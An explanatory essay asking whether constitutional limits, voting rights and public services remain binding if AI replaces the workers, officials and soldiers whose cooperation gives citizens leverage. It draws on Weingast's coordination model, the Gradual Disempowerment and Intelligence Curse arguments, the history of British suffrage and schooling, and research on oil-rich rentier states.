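# Can constitutions, labour law and public provision keep power accountable when AI systems do the work?

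## Why powerful people obey rules, and what AI could change

Constitutions, labour laws and duties of public provision limit what governments and employers may do. Political scientists have long asked why those limits hold where they do, since the people they restrain often control the police, money or jobs needed to enforce them. One answer is that rulers and employers need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can all refuse to cooperate. Since 2025 several researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that can do work employers now pay people to do, may weaken this dependence. Some rules might then stop working without being repealed.

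A rule is *binding*, in the sense used here, when a powerful actor obeys it because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. The *enforcer* is whoever can impose that loss, such as a voter, court, union, official, soldier or supplier. The enforcer's *leverage* is what they can withhold or inflict. This is a narrow view of rules. It matters for officials who weigh gains and losses before obeying the law, but many obey out of conviction or habit.

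### Parchment barriers

James Madison's *Federalist 48* (1788), one of a series of essays in favour of ratifying the US Constitution, is the classic warning against relying on a constitution's text alone. Most American states already had constitutions, and their drafters had relied mainly on written limits on the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts. Madison called these limits "parchment barriers" and thought experience had shown that they were greatly overrated.

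Madison was worried about encroachment by the legislature, not by a king or a president, partly because of its control over money. Only the legislature could tax people, he observed, and it had a strong influence over the pay of everyone in the other branches, which made them depend on it. So even this early version of the argument treats dependence as a source of power.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

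Madison wanted a stronger defence than written limits on power. Weingast (1997), a Stanford political scientist, gave a modern account of what that defence could be in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He argued that democracy lasts only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and modelled the problem as a game between a ruler and citizens who could stop him if they acted together.

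*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports a later laboratory version of the game. The ruler moves first. He can leave groups A and B alone, take from both, or take from only one. Each group he takes from loses 6, of which he gets 3 and the other 3 are wasted. If he takes only from A, he gives 1 of his 3 to B to keep B friendly. A and B then decide simultaneously whether to resist. Resistance works only if both groups resist, and a group that resists loses something whether or not it works.

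Suppose the ruler takes from both groups. Each group would resist if it were sure the other would too, but resisting alone fails and leaves a group worse off. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both groups resist and one in which neither does. Which one happens depends on what each group expects the other to do.

Now suppose the ruler takes only from A. B has just received 1 and would have to pay to give it back, so a selfish B stays quiet. A expects this and stays quiet too, and the ruler ends up with 2. If the players meet only once and care only about their own payoffs, the outcome in which the ruler leaves everyone alone is not an equilibrium, because he can always do better by robbing one group and bribing the other.

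Weingast's solution relies on politics continuing over time. B may be next year's victim, so B has a reason to support A this year if A will do the same in return. But the two groups still have to agree on what counts as an abuse worth resisting, and groups with different interests will draw that line in different places. A written constitution helps people who have force agree on when to use it together, though it has no force of its own. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, describe it as a source of focal points, which are options that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. If the constitution forbids holding prisoners without trial, A and B can both recognise a breach and expect each other to recognise it.

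Agreement of this kind often comes out of a crisis, as Weingast (2005) found in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, in cases such as England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The American election of 1800 is a smaller example, in which Federalist voters were in B's position. According to a passage by Weingast reproduced on the economics site Econlib, enough of them switched sides to vote out President John Adams because they had come to see their own party's use of power as illegitimate. Most constitutions do not last long enough to build up much of a record. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

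The laboratory results suggest that coordination is fragile even among people who meet repeatedly. Repeated play reduced divide-and-conquer compared with a single round, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. Cason and Mui attribute this to the fact that leaders also remember earlier rounds, which the original model leaves out. Leaders targeted beneficiaries who had resisted on someone else's behalf, and beneficiaries learned not to resist. When the experimenters shuffled the groups' labels each round so that the leader could no longer tell who had defied him, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often. Letting the two groups exchange simple messages also reduced divide-and-conquer substantially, especially when the beneficiary announced that it intended to resist.

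A game with a handful of players is very different from a coup, but the label-shuffling result isolates the effect of the ruler being able to see who resisted, which would matter a great deal in a real coup.

### The sum a ruler does

A ruler can stop obeying a rule because he thinks resistance has become less likely, even if the rule's wording and the penalty stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that breaking the rule gains him 10, which he keeps whatever happens next, and that he would lose 40 if he were removed from office. If he puts the chance of effective resistance at 40%, his expected loss is 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is more than 10, so he obeys. If he puts the chance at 20%, his expected loss is 8, so he breaks the rule. The tipping point is 25%, where the expected loss equals the gain.

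The same figures show how much a focal point can matter. Suppose resistance needs both groups, and each is ready to resist on half of all occasions. If they decide independently, both resist only a quarter of the time, and the expected cost is exactly 10, which leaves the ruler indifferent between obeying and breaking the rules. If a public rule leads them to resist on the same occasions, both resist half the time and the expected cost doubles to 20, even though neither group is more willing to resist than before.

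### Three sources of leverage

The game does not specify how the groups "resist", but that is the part that matters for the question of AI. In practice, people have three broad ways to make the powerful worse off.

People can put pressure on employers and the state by withholding work and taxes. A strike stops production, a tax revolt cuts state revenue, and skilled people can leave. This works only while the employer or the state needs what is being withheld. A strike no longer stops production if machines can take over the strikers' jobs within days.

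People who work for the state can refuse to carry out orders. A ruler who wants someone arrested needs police officers, clerks, jailers and judges, any of whom may stall, leak the plan or refuse. This leverage belongs to a much smaller group than the working population, and it could survive even if most private jobs disappeared. But it too lasts only while the state needs humans in those posts.

People can also act through votes, courts and protest. This is closest to what *accountability to the public* usually means: the public's ability to learn what power-holders do, to contest it, and to remove or penalise them. People can vote or sue the government even if nobody needs their work, but they depend on others to carry out the result. An election removes a president only if officials count the ballots honestly and then stop taking orders from the loser. A court's judgment takes effect only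 if someone pays the money or opens the cell door. A protest march can swing votes, stop work, and confront a government with the possibility that its soldiers will not shoot.

So people who have lost their economic usefulness would keep their votes and their right to sue, but the worth of both would depend heavily on who or what carries out election results and court judgments. If AI systems do that job and obey only the person at the top, votes and judgments will do much less to constrain that person. They might remain effective if the systems refuse unlawful orders, as one proposal for government AI would require.

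### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest version of the worry. It argues that people may gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. This could happen through many ordinary decisions to use AI, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies and states serve human wants fairly well at present, and ask what keeps them doing so. One reason is *explicit* control, which is what people do on purpose to steer the system, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is *implicit* control, which comes from the system's reliance on human labour and thought. A government that wants a productive economy has to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read, whatever it thinks of them. Even a totalitarian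 state needs people to staff its security services, and cannot treat them or their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may be the more important of the two, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

This distinction does not fully separate control that depends on people being needed from control that does not. The paper lists strikes among the ways people explicitly steer the economy, but a strike works only because the employer needs the strikers. Some explicit control therefore disappears when employers stop relying on workers.

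In the process they describe, competition pushes firms to hand over work and then decisions to AI, because a firm that insists on human oversight at every step will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. States feel the same pressure from other states. As AI does more of the work, less income reaches people as wages (labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century), and people have less to spend as consumers. Tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits, so the state has less to gain from developing its citizens' skills. Automated policing and surveillance reduce the number of people who could refuse an order, and make it easier to spot unrest early. Early detection repeats the laboratory finding on a larger scale, because a ruler who can see who resists can punish them one at a time.

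The paper argues that voters might not stop this because each system influences the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state taxed AI and shared out the proceeds as a remedy, citizens who once funded the state would live off it, which would give the state leverage over them.

This argument describes mechanisms, and the authors do not claim to have measured them. They propose measures that somebody would need to collect, such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The argument depends most on the step from "the state relies on people less" to "the state serves people worse". That step is a claim about history as much as about software. If it is right, there should be evidence for it in how workers and soldiers won the vote, and in oil-rich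 states whose governments can manage without taxing their residents.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays. They argue that powerful actors, by which they mean states, corporations and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people because people bring them a return, through taxes or profits, and affect whether they stay in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. AI that can replace labour removes the return, so a state or company that earns its money from AI loses its incentive to invest in people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations.

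Many people argue that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because customers will always want a human being. Drago and Laine agree that parents will still want human teachers, but they question who will pay for the schools once an educated population no longer brings in revenue. They also suggest that if states came to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as oil producers rely on oil, that would be evidence that the curse had begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

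In the invented example above, this argument changes the ruler's gain from breaking his promise to fund the schools. If closing them no longer reduces his own income, that gain rises, perhaps from 10 to 18. The rule then fails even if the chance of resistance stays at 40% and the expected cost at 16.

The two works also disagree about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly picture human elites who no longer need anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the elites could lose power too, to systems that nobody really controls. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) is closer to Drago and Laine. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, he argues that capital and labour have always needed each other, that democratic institutions rest partly on that mutual need, and that elites freed from it would have no incentive to support even a basic income for the people they displaced.

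### The plainest objection

Legal rights, property rights and the vote do not formally depend on having a job. A retired bus driver has the same vote as a working one. She can sue the council, and nobody may take her house because she has stopped being productive. Politicians in most democracies actively court pensioners, although hardly any pensioners could hurt the economy by going on strike. That would be very hard to explain if politicians cared about people only for their economic usefulness.

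The objection rules out any simple claim that people lose their rights when they lose their wages. But the pensioner lives in a state that people run. Taxpayers fund her pension, clerks pay it, and if a government tried to cancel the election, she would not have to face its soldiers alone. Her case shows that one group can do without economic leverage while others still have it, but no society has yet tested whether everyone could do without it at the same time.

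Drago and Laine also concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that an incentive to change society does not guarantee the change, because cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia. They give the example of Norway, which escaped the resource curse and was a stable democracy before it found oil. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, says in its survey of the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*, that it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is. Among its reasons for worrying less is that advanced AI might itself help people solve the problem, if they avoid the other dangers first.

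It is also uncertain how much work AI will take over. Firms already use it for some tasks they used to pay people to do, but economists dispute whether this will lead to large-scale displacement. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in their 2023 history of technology *Power and Progress*, expected AI to lower many people's wages without creating mass joblessness. Carvalho, who quotes them, thinks the effects could go much further, but he presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome at the bad end of the range. AI systems have improved a great deal since both forecasts were made, and neither forecast settles the question.

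But workers can lose leverage well before they lose their jobs, so employment figures alone would not show the loss. A union's threat to strike weakens as soon as the employer has a believable substitute for its members, even if the employer never uses it and every member is still on the payroll.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

Arguments at the scale of "the economy" and "the state" are hard to check. Particular rules are easier, because each has a text, a target and somebody who can make trouble when the target ignores it. Four questions bring these out:

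1. Whom does the rule restrain?
2. Who can enforce it?
3. What can the enforcer withhold?
4. Does that still work if AI does the job?

In another invented case, a law forbids the president to send troops against strikers without parliament's consent. Parliament can enforce the law by refusing to fund the army, and the soldiers can enforce it by staying in their barracks. If autonomous drones replace the soldiers, only parliament can still enforce it, by refusing to pay for fuel and spare parts. Whether the law still restrains the president then depends on how long the drones can fly on what he has already bought.

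## How workers and soldiers gained the vote and public schools

In 1830 about one man in eight in the United Kingdom could vote for a member of Parliament, and no woman could. By the end of 1918 Parliament had given the vote to all men and to most women over 30. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes changes like this to citizens' bargaining power, since leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". If people got their rights that way, machines that can work and fight would put those rights at risk. But governments also give way to people they fear but don't need, and elites sometimes share power for reasons of their own. These explanations have different implications for AI, so it matters which one fits the record.

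### Four reform acts

*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of adult men who could vote after each of Britain's main reforms. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, so halving the figures for earlier reforms gives a rough share of all adults.

| Reform | Adult men with the vote | All adults, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | 11.8% | 6% |
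| 1832 | 17.4% | 9% |
| 1867 | 33% | 17% |
| 1884 | about 55% | 28% |
| 1918 | all | most |

The 1832 Act, for all its fame, was a small step. It raised the electorate of England and Wales from around 366,000 to around 650,000, according to The Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, and most of the new voters were middle class. Many urban workers got the vote in 1867 and many farm labourers in 1884. Women and people under 21, who together made up about three-quarters of the population, had no vote throughout the century, as Spychal (2026) explains in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*

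### A promise nobody would believe

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution led rich elites to give the vote to people who would use it to tax the rich. Fear alone doesn't explain why elites gave up power, because they would have lost less by paying the poor to stay quiet.

In the model, the poor are the majority, the elite governs, and each year is either calm or dangerous. In a calm year the poor would gain nothing from a revolt. In a dangerous year a revolt would succeed, destroying part of the country's wealth and leaving the poor to share the rest. The elite sees what kind of year it is and decides whether to extend the vote. If it keeps power, it also decides how much to tax itself to benefit the poor. Then the poor decide whether to revolt. The tax rate is limited because, above a certain level, the rich would move their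 assets into activities the state cannot tax.

In an invented example, a poor household earns 50 a year. Taxing the rich up to the ceiling would raise that to 60, and a revolution would leave the household with 56 every year from then on. When a dangerous year comes, the elite offers to pay the full 10 every year. But the poor know that the elite will have no reason to pay in safe years. If one year in ten is dangerous, the household can expect about 51 a year over the long run, so it does better by revolting. If eight years in ten are dangerous, it can expect about 58, so it accepts the offer. The break-even point is six dangerous years in ten.

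So when danger is rare, the elite can prevent a revolution only by extending the vote. The poor majority will then set the tax in calm years as well as dangerous ones, and the household gets 60 every year. Unlike a promise, extending the vote is a commitment, because the majority, not the elite, will decide next year's tax.

An odd consequence of the model is that a working class organised well enough to be dangerous nearly every year is less likely to win political power, because it can keep collecting payments without that power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck's government built a welfare state but kept parliament weak. Most German men could vote after 1870, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

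### If revolt becomes harmless

In the model, if the government can put down any revolt with almost no effort, every year is calm, and the elite sets the tax at zero and never extends the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model is less clear about what happens to people who can already vote, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away. They defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed. But their own account of France contains a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year. The model therefore predicts that an elite with nothing to fear will make no new concessions, but it doesn't predict whether that elite will take back earlier ones.

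In the model, the rich live off their own assets and gain no income from poor people's work, so they share power only because they fear revolt. Replacing factory workers with machines would therefore not reduce the pressure to share power, and might increase it, since a wider gap between rich and poor makes revolution more attractive. Replacing police and soldiers with machines would reduce that pressure if the machines could defeat a revolt that human forces could not or would not.

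The right to vote restrains whoever holds office, because voters can remove them at the next election. The crowds of 1831 could not vote, so they put pressure on the government by disrupting public order. Even without stopping anyone from voting, AI could remove the risk of disorder that a government faces when it ignores an election result.

### How well the fear of revolution fits Britain

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots had broken out the year before, and more followed while the House of Lords blocked the bill. The next reform also followed unrest. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but failed because the House of Commons saw no need for it. After an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park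 in 1866, Parliament passed a more radical bill within about a year.

The 1832 Act fits the model less well. Acemoglu and Robinson say that a partial extension of the vote works as a commitment only if it makes the poor a majority of voters, and after 1832 more than four in five men still could not vote. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that much of the elite had its own reasons to want more voters. Before 1832, some members of Parliament represented as few as 100 voters, and a politician could win such a seat by doing personal favours for the few who might switch sides. The rest of the elite gained little from this. Meanwhile, the cities were growing fast, and life expectancy in the large provincial ones was only 29 years. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32.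 Rich people caught it too, so they would have gained from better drains.

A larger electorate changes what a politician has to offer. Favours that win over 20 voters are no use when there are 5,000, but a sewer benefits them all. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, a majority of the elite can gain from this shift towards public services, and so vote to extend the franchise even when people without the vote pose no threat.

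They find support in the public accounts. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Welfare spending fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to under 1% for most of the rest of the century. That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the elite was buying off a revolution in 1832.

Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence of redistribution comes mostly from after the 1832 reform. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the Liberal governments of 1906–14 introduced state pensions and health and unemployment insurance. The two accounts may therefore fit different reforms. Better public services are a plausible motive for giving the middle class the vote in 1832, while the reforms that gave workers the vote did lead to redistribution, though it took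 decades. Lizzeri and Persico say their explanation complements the one based on the threat of revolution.

Basu and colleagues used 300 House of Commons votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted a share more than 50 percentage points higher than otherwise similar Conservatives. Whatever their party, MPs from constituencies with very unequal earnings wanted a share 10 to 20 points lower than MPs from constituencies with very equal earnings.

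That last result fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which inequality forces the elite to give way. The MPs of unequal places resisted reform, and Basu and colleagues credit *falling* inequality with much of Britain's democratisation. Both effects could exist at once. If AI made incomes much more unequal, the poor might have more reason to revolt and the rich more reason to hold on to power. Basu and colleagues also disagree with Lizzeri and Persico, who see sewers as the reason for extending the vote. They think new voters demanded sewers after getting it.

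### A test across Europe

Historians disagree about whether Britain was ever close to revolution. The Chartists led the century's largest mass movement and demanded votes for working men, but they held their great demonstration in 1848 and won nothing. The theory that fear of revolution led Parliament to extend the vote can account for this if the Chartists were not really dangerous and the rioters of 1866 were. That explanation needs evidence of danger other than the fact that Parliament gave way, because otherwise the theory can explain any outcome.

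Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, get around this by using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a sign of how worried each European government should have been between 1820 and 1938. Such events showed both rulers and would-be rebels that revolution was possible, and a country's own suffrage debates are unlikely to have caused them. According to Democratic Audit's plain-language account of the research, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. If the chance of reform in a given year was 4%, that would raise it to about 7%. The link was stronger for countries close to the revolution in language or geography.

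This is better evidence than a list of riots, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. News of a revolution can also make people believe in its cause, so a parliament might extend the vote because its members had been persuaded. Persuasion also spreads more easily between countries that share a language.

Fear of revolt does not explain votes for women. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that Britain's suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution and attribute their success mostly to changing social values. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of suffrage worldwide, finds that poorer men generally won the vote as a response to revolutionary threats, while parties gave it to women in the hope of winning elections. So women, about half of all adults, may have gained the vote largely because people who already had it were competing for power. If so, accountability can spread without a new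 threat of revolution each time, provided elections already decide who governs.

### Soldiers

The claim that armies brought people rights is an old one. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an ancient example: bronze was scarce and could arm only a small warrior elite, while iron could arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell after iron arrived.

In Britain, the First World War seems to have persuaded reluctant MPs, mainly Conservatives, to accept votes for all men in 1918. Basu and colleagues suggest that the war made it harder to exclude any men from the vote. Mass armies may also have changed taxation. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily when they were conscripting everyone else, because it seemed unfair to ask only ordinary people for sacrifices. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, Paglayan (2021)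 cites their work among studies that cast doubt on whether democracies redistribute more than autocracies.

A government with millions of men in uniform, though, both depends on them and has to worry about what they will do when they come home, so it is hard to tell whether need or fear led it to extend the vote. Sweden helps to separate the two because it stayed out of the war and did not need a wartime army. Its Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 but gave way in 1918, after an economic crisis and workers' protests frightened the upper classes. The protests looked to the Conservatives like the start of a revolution, which Russia had just had and Germany was having. Aidt and Jensen find strong support for the threat of revolution as a cause of reform and only "some evidence" that war triggered it.

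### Schools came before votes

If the vote owed more to fear than to need, need might seem to explain public schooling better. Many economists and political scientists had argued that poor people got schools by voting for them. Britain appears to fit that argument. Parliament committed itself to universal education in 1870, three years after it gave many urban workers the vote, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100% by 1900.

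Paglayan tested this using data on 109 countries from 1820 to 2010 and found that Britain's sequence was unusual. In the 33 European and Latin American countries where she traced when the state first became involved, central governments began to intervene in primary schooling an average of 107 years before democracy. Across the countries that ever became democratic, about 70% of children were already in primary school just before the change.

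Her main method compares the rise in enrolment in countries that became democratic with the rise over the same years in countries that did not. Enrolment was rising almost everywhere, so democracy appears to add 30 percentage points if this comparison is left out. Once it is included, the estimate is slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Before 1945, enrolment was already rising faster in the countries that later became democratic, so for that period she compared changes in the trend instead, and again found no sign that democracy expanded primary schooling.

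However, in the quarter of democratising countries where most children were not yet in school, democracy did raise primary enrolment on two of her three measures of democracy. This makes sense if politicians follow the majority, since a majority without schools will ask for them. It may also explain what happened in Britain, where most ten-year-olds were out of school in 1870.

Governments that people could not vote out had different reasons for educating them. Prussia, where Frederick II made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, and France, which passed its first primary education law in 1833, wanted loyal and obedient subjects who would pay taxes and fight. Some rulers warned that schools should not encourage social mobility. The Soviet Union under Stalin and China in the 1950s wanted skilled workers for their factories. Paglayan treats this evidence about motives as suggestive, and her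 statistical checks on the industrial motive gave mixed results. Her later book, *Raised to Obey*, puts more weight on fear. According to the abstract in *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of autocracies*, governments invested in schools when elites became anxious about mass violence.

Her findings give some support to the intelligence curse, because they show that governments provided a valuable service to people with little political power when doing so suited the state. But those people waited about a century for democracy, so being useful to the state did not quickly bring them rights.

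They also suggest that schools could survive the end of human work in a form nobody would want. A government that no longer needs engineers may still want obedience, so it could keep schools open but change what they teach. This change would not show up in enrolment figures. Across countries today, the number of years young people spend in school is almost uncorrelated with the share of students who reach a satisfactory level in mathematics (the correlation is 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match).

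### Do rights lapse when the need ends?

Pensioners such as a retired bus driver have no labour to withhold but keep their political influence, which suggests that political rights can outlast the leverage that won them. Britain's state pension was a new benefit for people whose working lives were over, introduced by governments that answered to a much wider electorate than those of 1830. The vote also lasted as a commitment should, since a farm labourer who got it in 1884 because Parliament was afraid of men like him still had it at 75, when nobody feared him.

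But as with the bus driver, other people in the pensioner's country still worked. They had their own reasons to defend his pension, because they expected to grow old too, many had elderly parents, and, like group B in Weingast's game, they might be the next to lose out. In the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear, funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, a pensioner's children would have no more economic leverage than the pensioner.

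The vote works best for people who can form part of a majority. Pensioners also have the numbers to do so, but some other groups without economic leverage do not. Paglayan found that when most children were already in school, new democracies did not extend primary schooling to the rest, even where those left out were a sizeable poor minority.

If hardly anyone worked, people without jobs would make up nearly the whole electorate and could win any election. It is unclear whether the people in power would have to accept the result. The case of pensioners can't settle this, because they live among workers. States that get most of their money from oil are a closer test.

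## Oil states: governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

An oil field can earn a government billions while employing only a few thousand people, and most of the customers may live abroad. A government with enough oil therefore needs very little money from its own population. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government relies mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its residents' work. According to the intelligence curse argument, AI will give governments similar incentives, so the effects of those incentives in oil states are relevant here.

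### How oil money could weaken accountability

*Rent* here means what a seller earns above the cost of production. If a barrel costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study largely about Iran, and Hazem Beblawi narrowed it in 1987. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) summarises Beblawi's definition: foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to earn it, while the rest distribute or spend it.

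Beblawi's co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, developed the argument about taxation. Many historians think parliaments in England and France gained power because monarchs needed to raise taxes. A ruler with oil revenue can leave people's wages untaxed. People who pay no tax have less reason to ask where the money goes, and they can't put pressure on the ruler by refusing to pay.

The ruler can also spend the money on patronage, which is jobs, contracts and subsidies given in return for loyalty. He can use it to stop business associations or civic groups from becoming independent of the state. If people still demand a say, he can pay for more police and soldiers. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s let the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard. In the ruler's sum, patronage makes people less likely to resist, and security forces make resistance less likely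 to succeed.

John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, questioned the argument about taxes. He found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but those revolts did not lead to pressure for democracy.

### The argument over the numbers

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later, controlling for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and OECD membership. His model implied that oil dependence as high as Angola's, Nigeria's or Kuwait's would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score, which fits the theory, since farming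 employs many people and usually brings the state little rent.

He also looked for the mechanisms. If oil harms democracy partly by sparing people taxes, adding taxation to the model should shrink the estimated effect of oil. It shrank by 17%. Adding government consumption shrank it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These measures are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

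Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he allowed for everything that stays fixed about each country, such as its geography and colonial past. Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in much more than oil, and the reasons for Saudi autocracy may be older than the oil industry.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past to test whether resource wealth harms democracy. They assembled data going back to 1800 and followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. If resources harm democracy, a country should become less democratic as its resource income grows. They saw that pattern in only eight of the 53. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

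Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data but reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. If the two groups were otherwise similar, oil may well have held back democracy, and following only the oil states over time would not reveal this.

Andersen and Ross also thought that Haber and Menaldo had mixed two different periods. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of large international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. They cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

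Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7% a year for countries without much oil and 1.56% for producers. If those rates held for 20 years, about 53% of the countries without much oil would become democratic, compared with about 27% of the producers.

The timing fits the nationalisations, but Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that the nationalisations were the cause. Their estimate of the effect's size also depends heavily on when they assume the change happened. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

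Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no reliable long-run effect of oil on democracy in 61 oil-producing countries between 1974 and 2008, and said that Andersen and Ross's result for the years after 1980 did not hold up. But when they used the same measure of democracy as Andersen and Ross, they left out nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Such countries can't show whether democracy falls when oil income rises, but if oil keeps autocrats in power, they may be where it has done so most effectively. The sample also contains only oil producers, so the study can't directly compare them with countries that have no oil.

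Most of the research still finds some effect. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Blanco and colleagues describe this effect as small, and note that it was stronger in the Middle East and North Africa and positive in Latin America. But Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that other scholars have mistaken the effects of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide curse.

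The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can make the rich in Latin America less opposed to democracy. His argument fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote, in which the rich resist democracy because poor voters will tax them. The rich have a lot to fear where incomes are very unequal, as in much of Latin America, but they have less to lose if oil can pay for what poor voters want.

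The best-supported claim is that, since about 1980, oil-rich autocracies have tended to last longer. In Ross's review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. Whether oil weakens existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, while *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that the effect of a windfall depended on the regime that received it and that democracies did not change.

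Acemoglu and Robinson's model also leaves open whether an elite will take back power it has already shared. Much of the worry about AI is that people in democracies will lose influence they already have, and oil provides much less evidence about that.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway and Kuwait both have small populations, a great deal of oil and very large investment funds. But when the oil money arrived, Norway's government already answered to voters and taxpayers, while Kuwait's ruler answered mainly to his family and a small class of merchants.

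Norway had been an independent democracy for more than 60 years when it found its first major oil field in 1969. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised its finance ministry, also points to its capable civil service, low corruption, working courts and watchful press. People already had ways to find out where the oil money was going.

Norway also kept taxing its citizens, who still pay income tax and a 25% value-added tax on most purchases. About 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, so Norway isn't really a rentier state by the definition used here. The state puts its oil revenue into a *sovereign wealth fund*, a pool of investments that a state owns on behalf of its public. The fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

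Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule that, over time, they should spend from the fund only what they expect it to earn after inflation. They now estimate that return at 3% a year. On the figures above, this comes to about $9,000 per person a year, so ordinary taxes still have to pay for most public services.

The rule restrains the cabinet, which will often be tempted to spend more. Parliament can enforce it by refusing to pass a budget, and voters can remove parties that ignore it. Courts can't enforce it, because it is a political commitment. If AI did most of the work, parliament and voters could still enforce the rule, but wage taxes would bring in much less. The government would then have to find other revenue, cut services or draw more from the fund. The rule would protect the savings, but it wouldn't keep the state dependent on its taxpayers.

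Kuwait's ruler once needed money from merchants who traded by sea and dealt in pearls, and they could ask for a say in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwaitis pay no income tax. Kuwait created its first oil fund in 1953, decades before Norway, but the law forbids the fund's staff to publish details about it.

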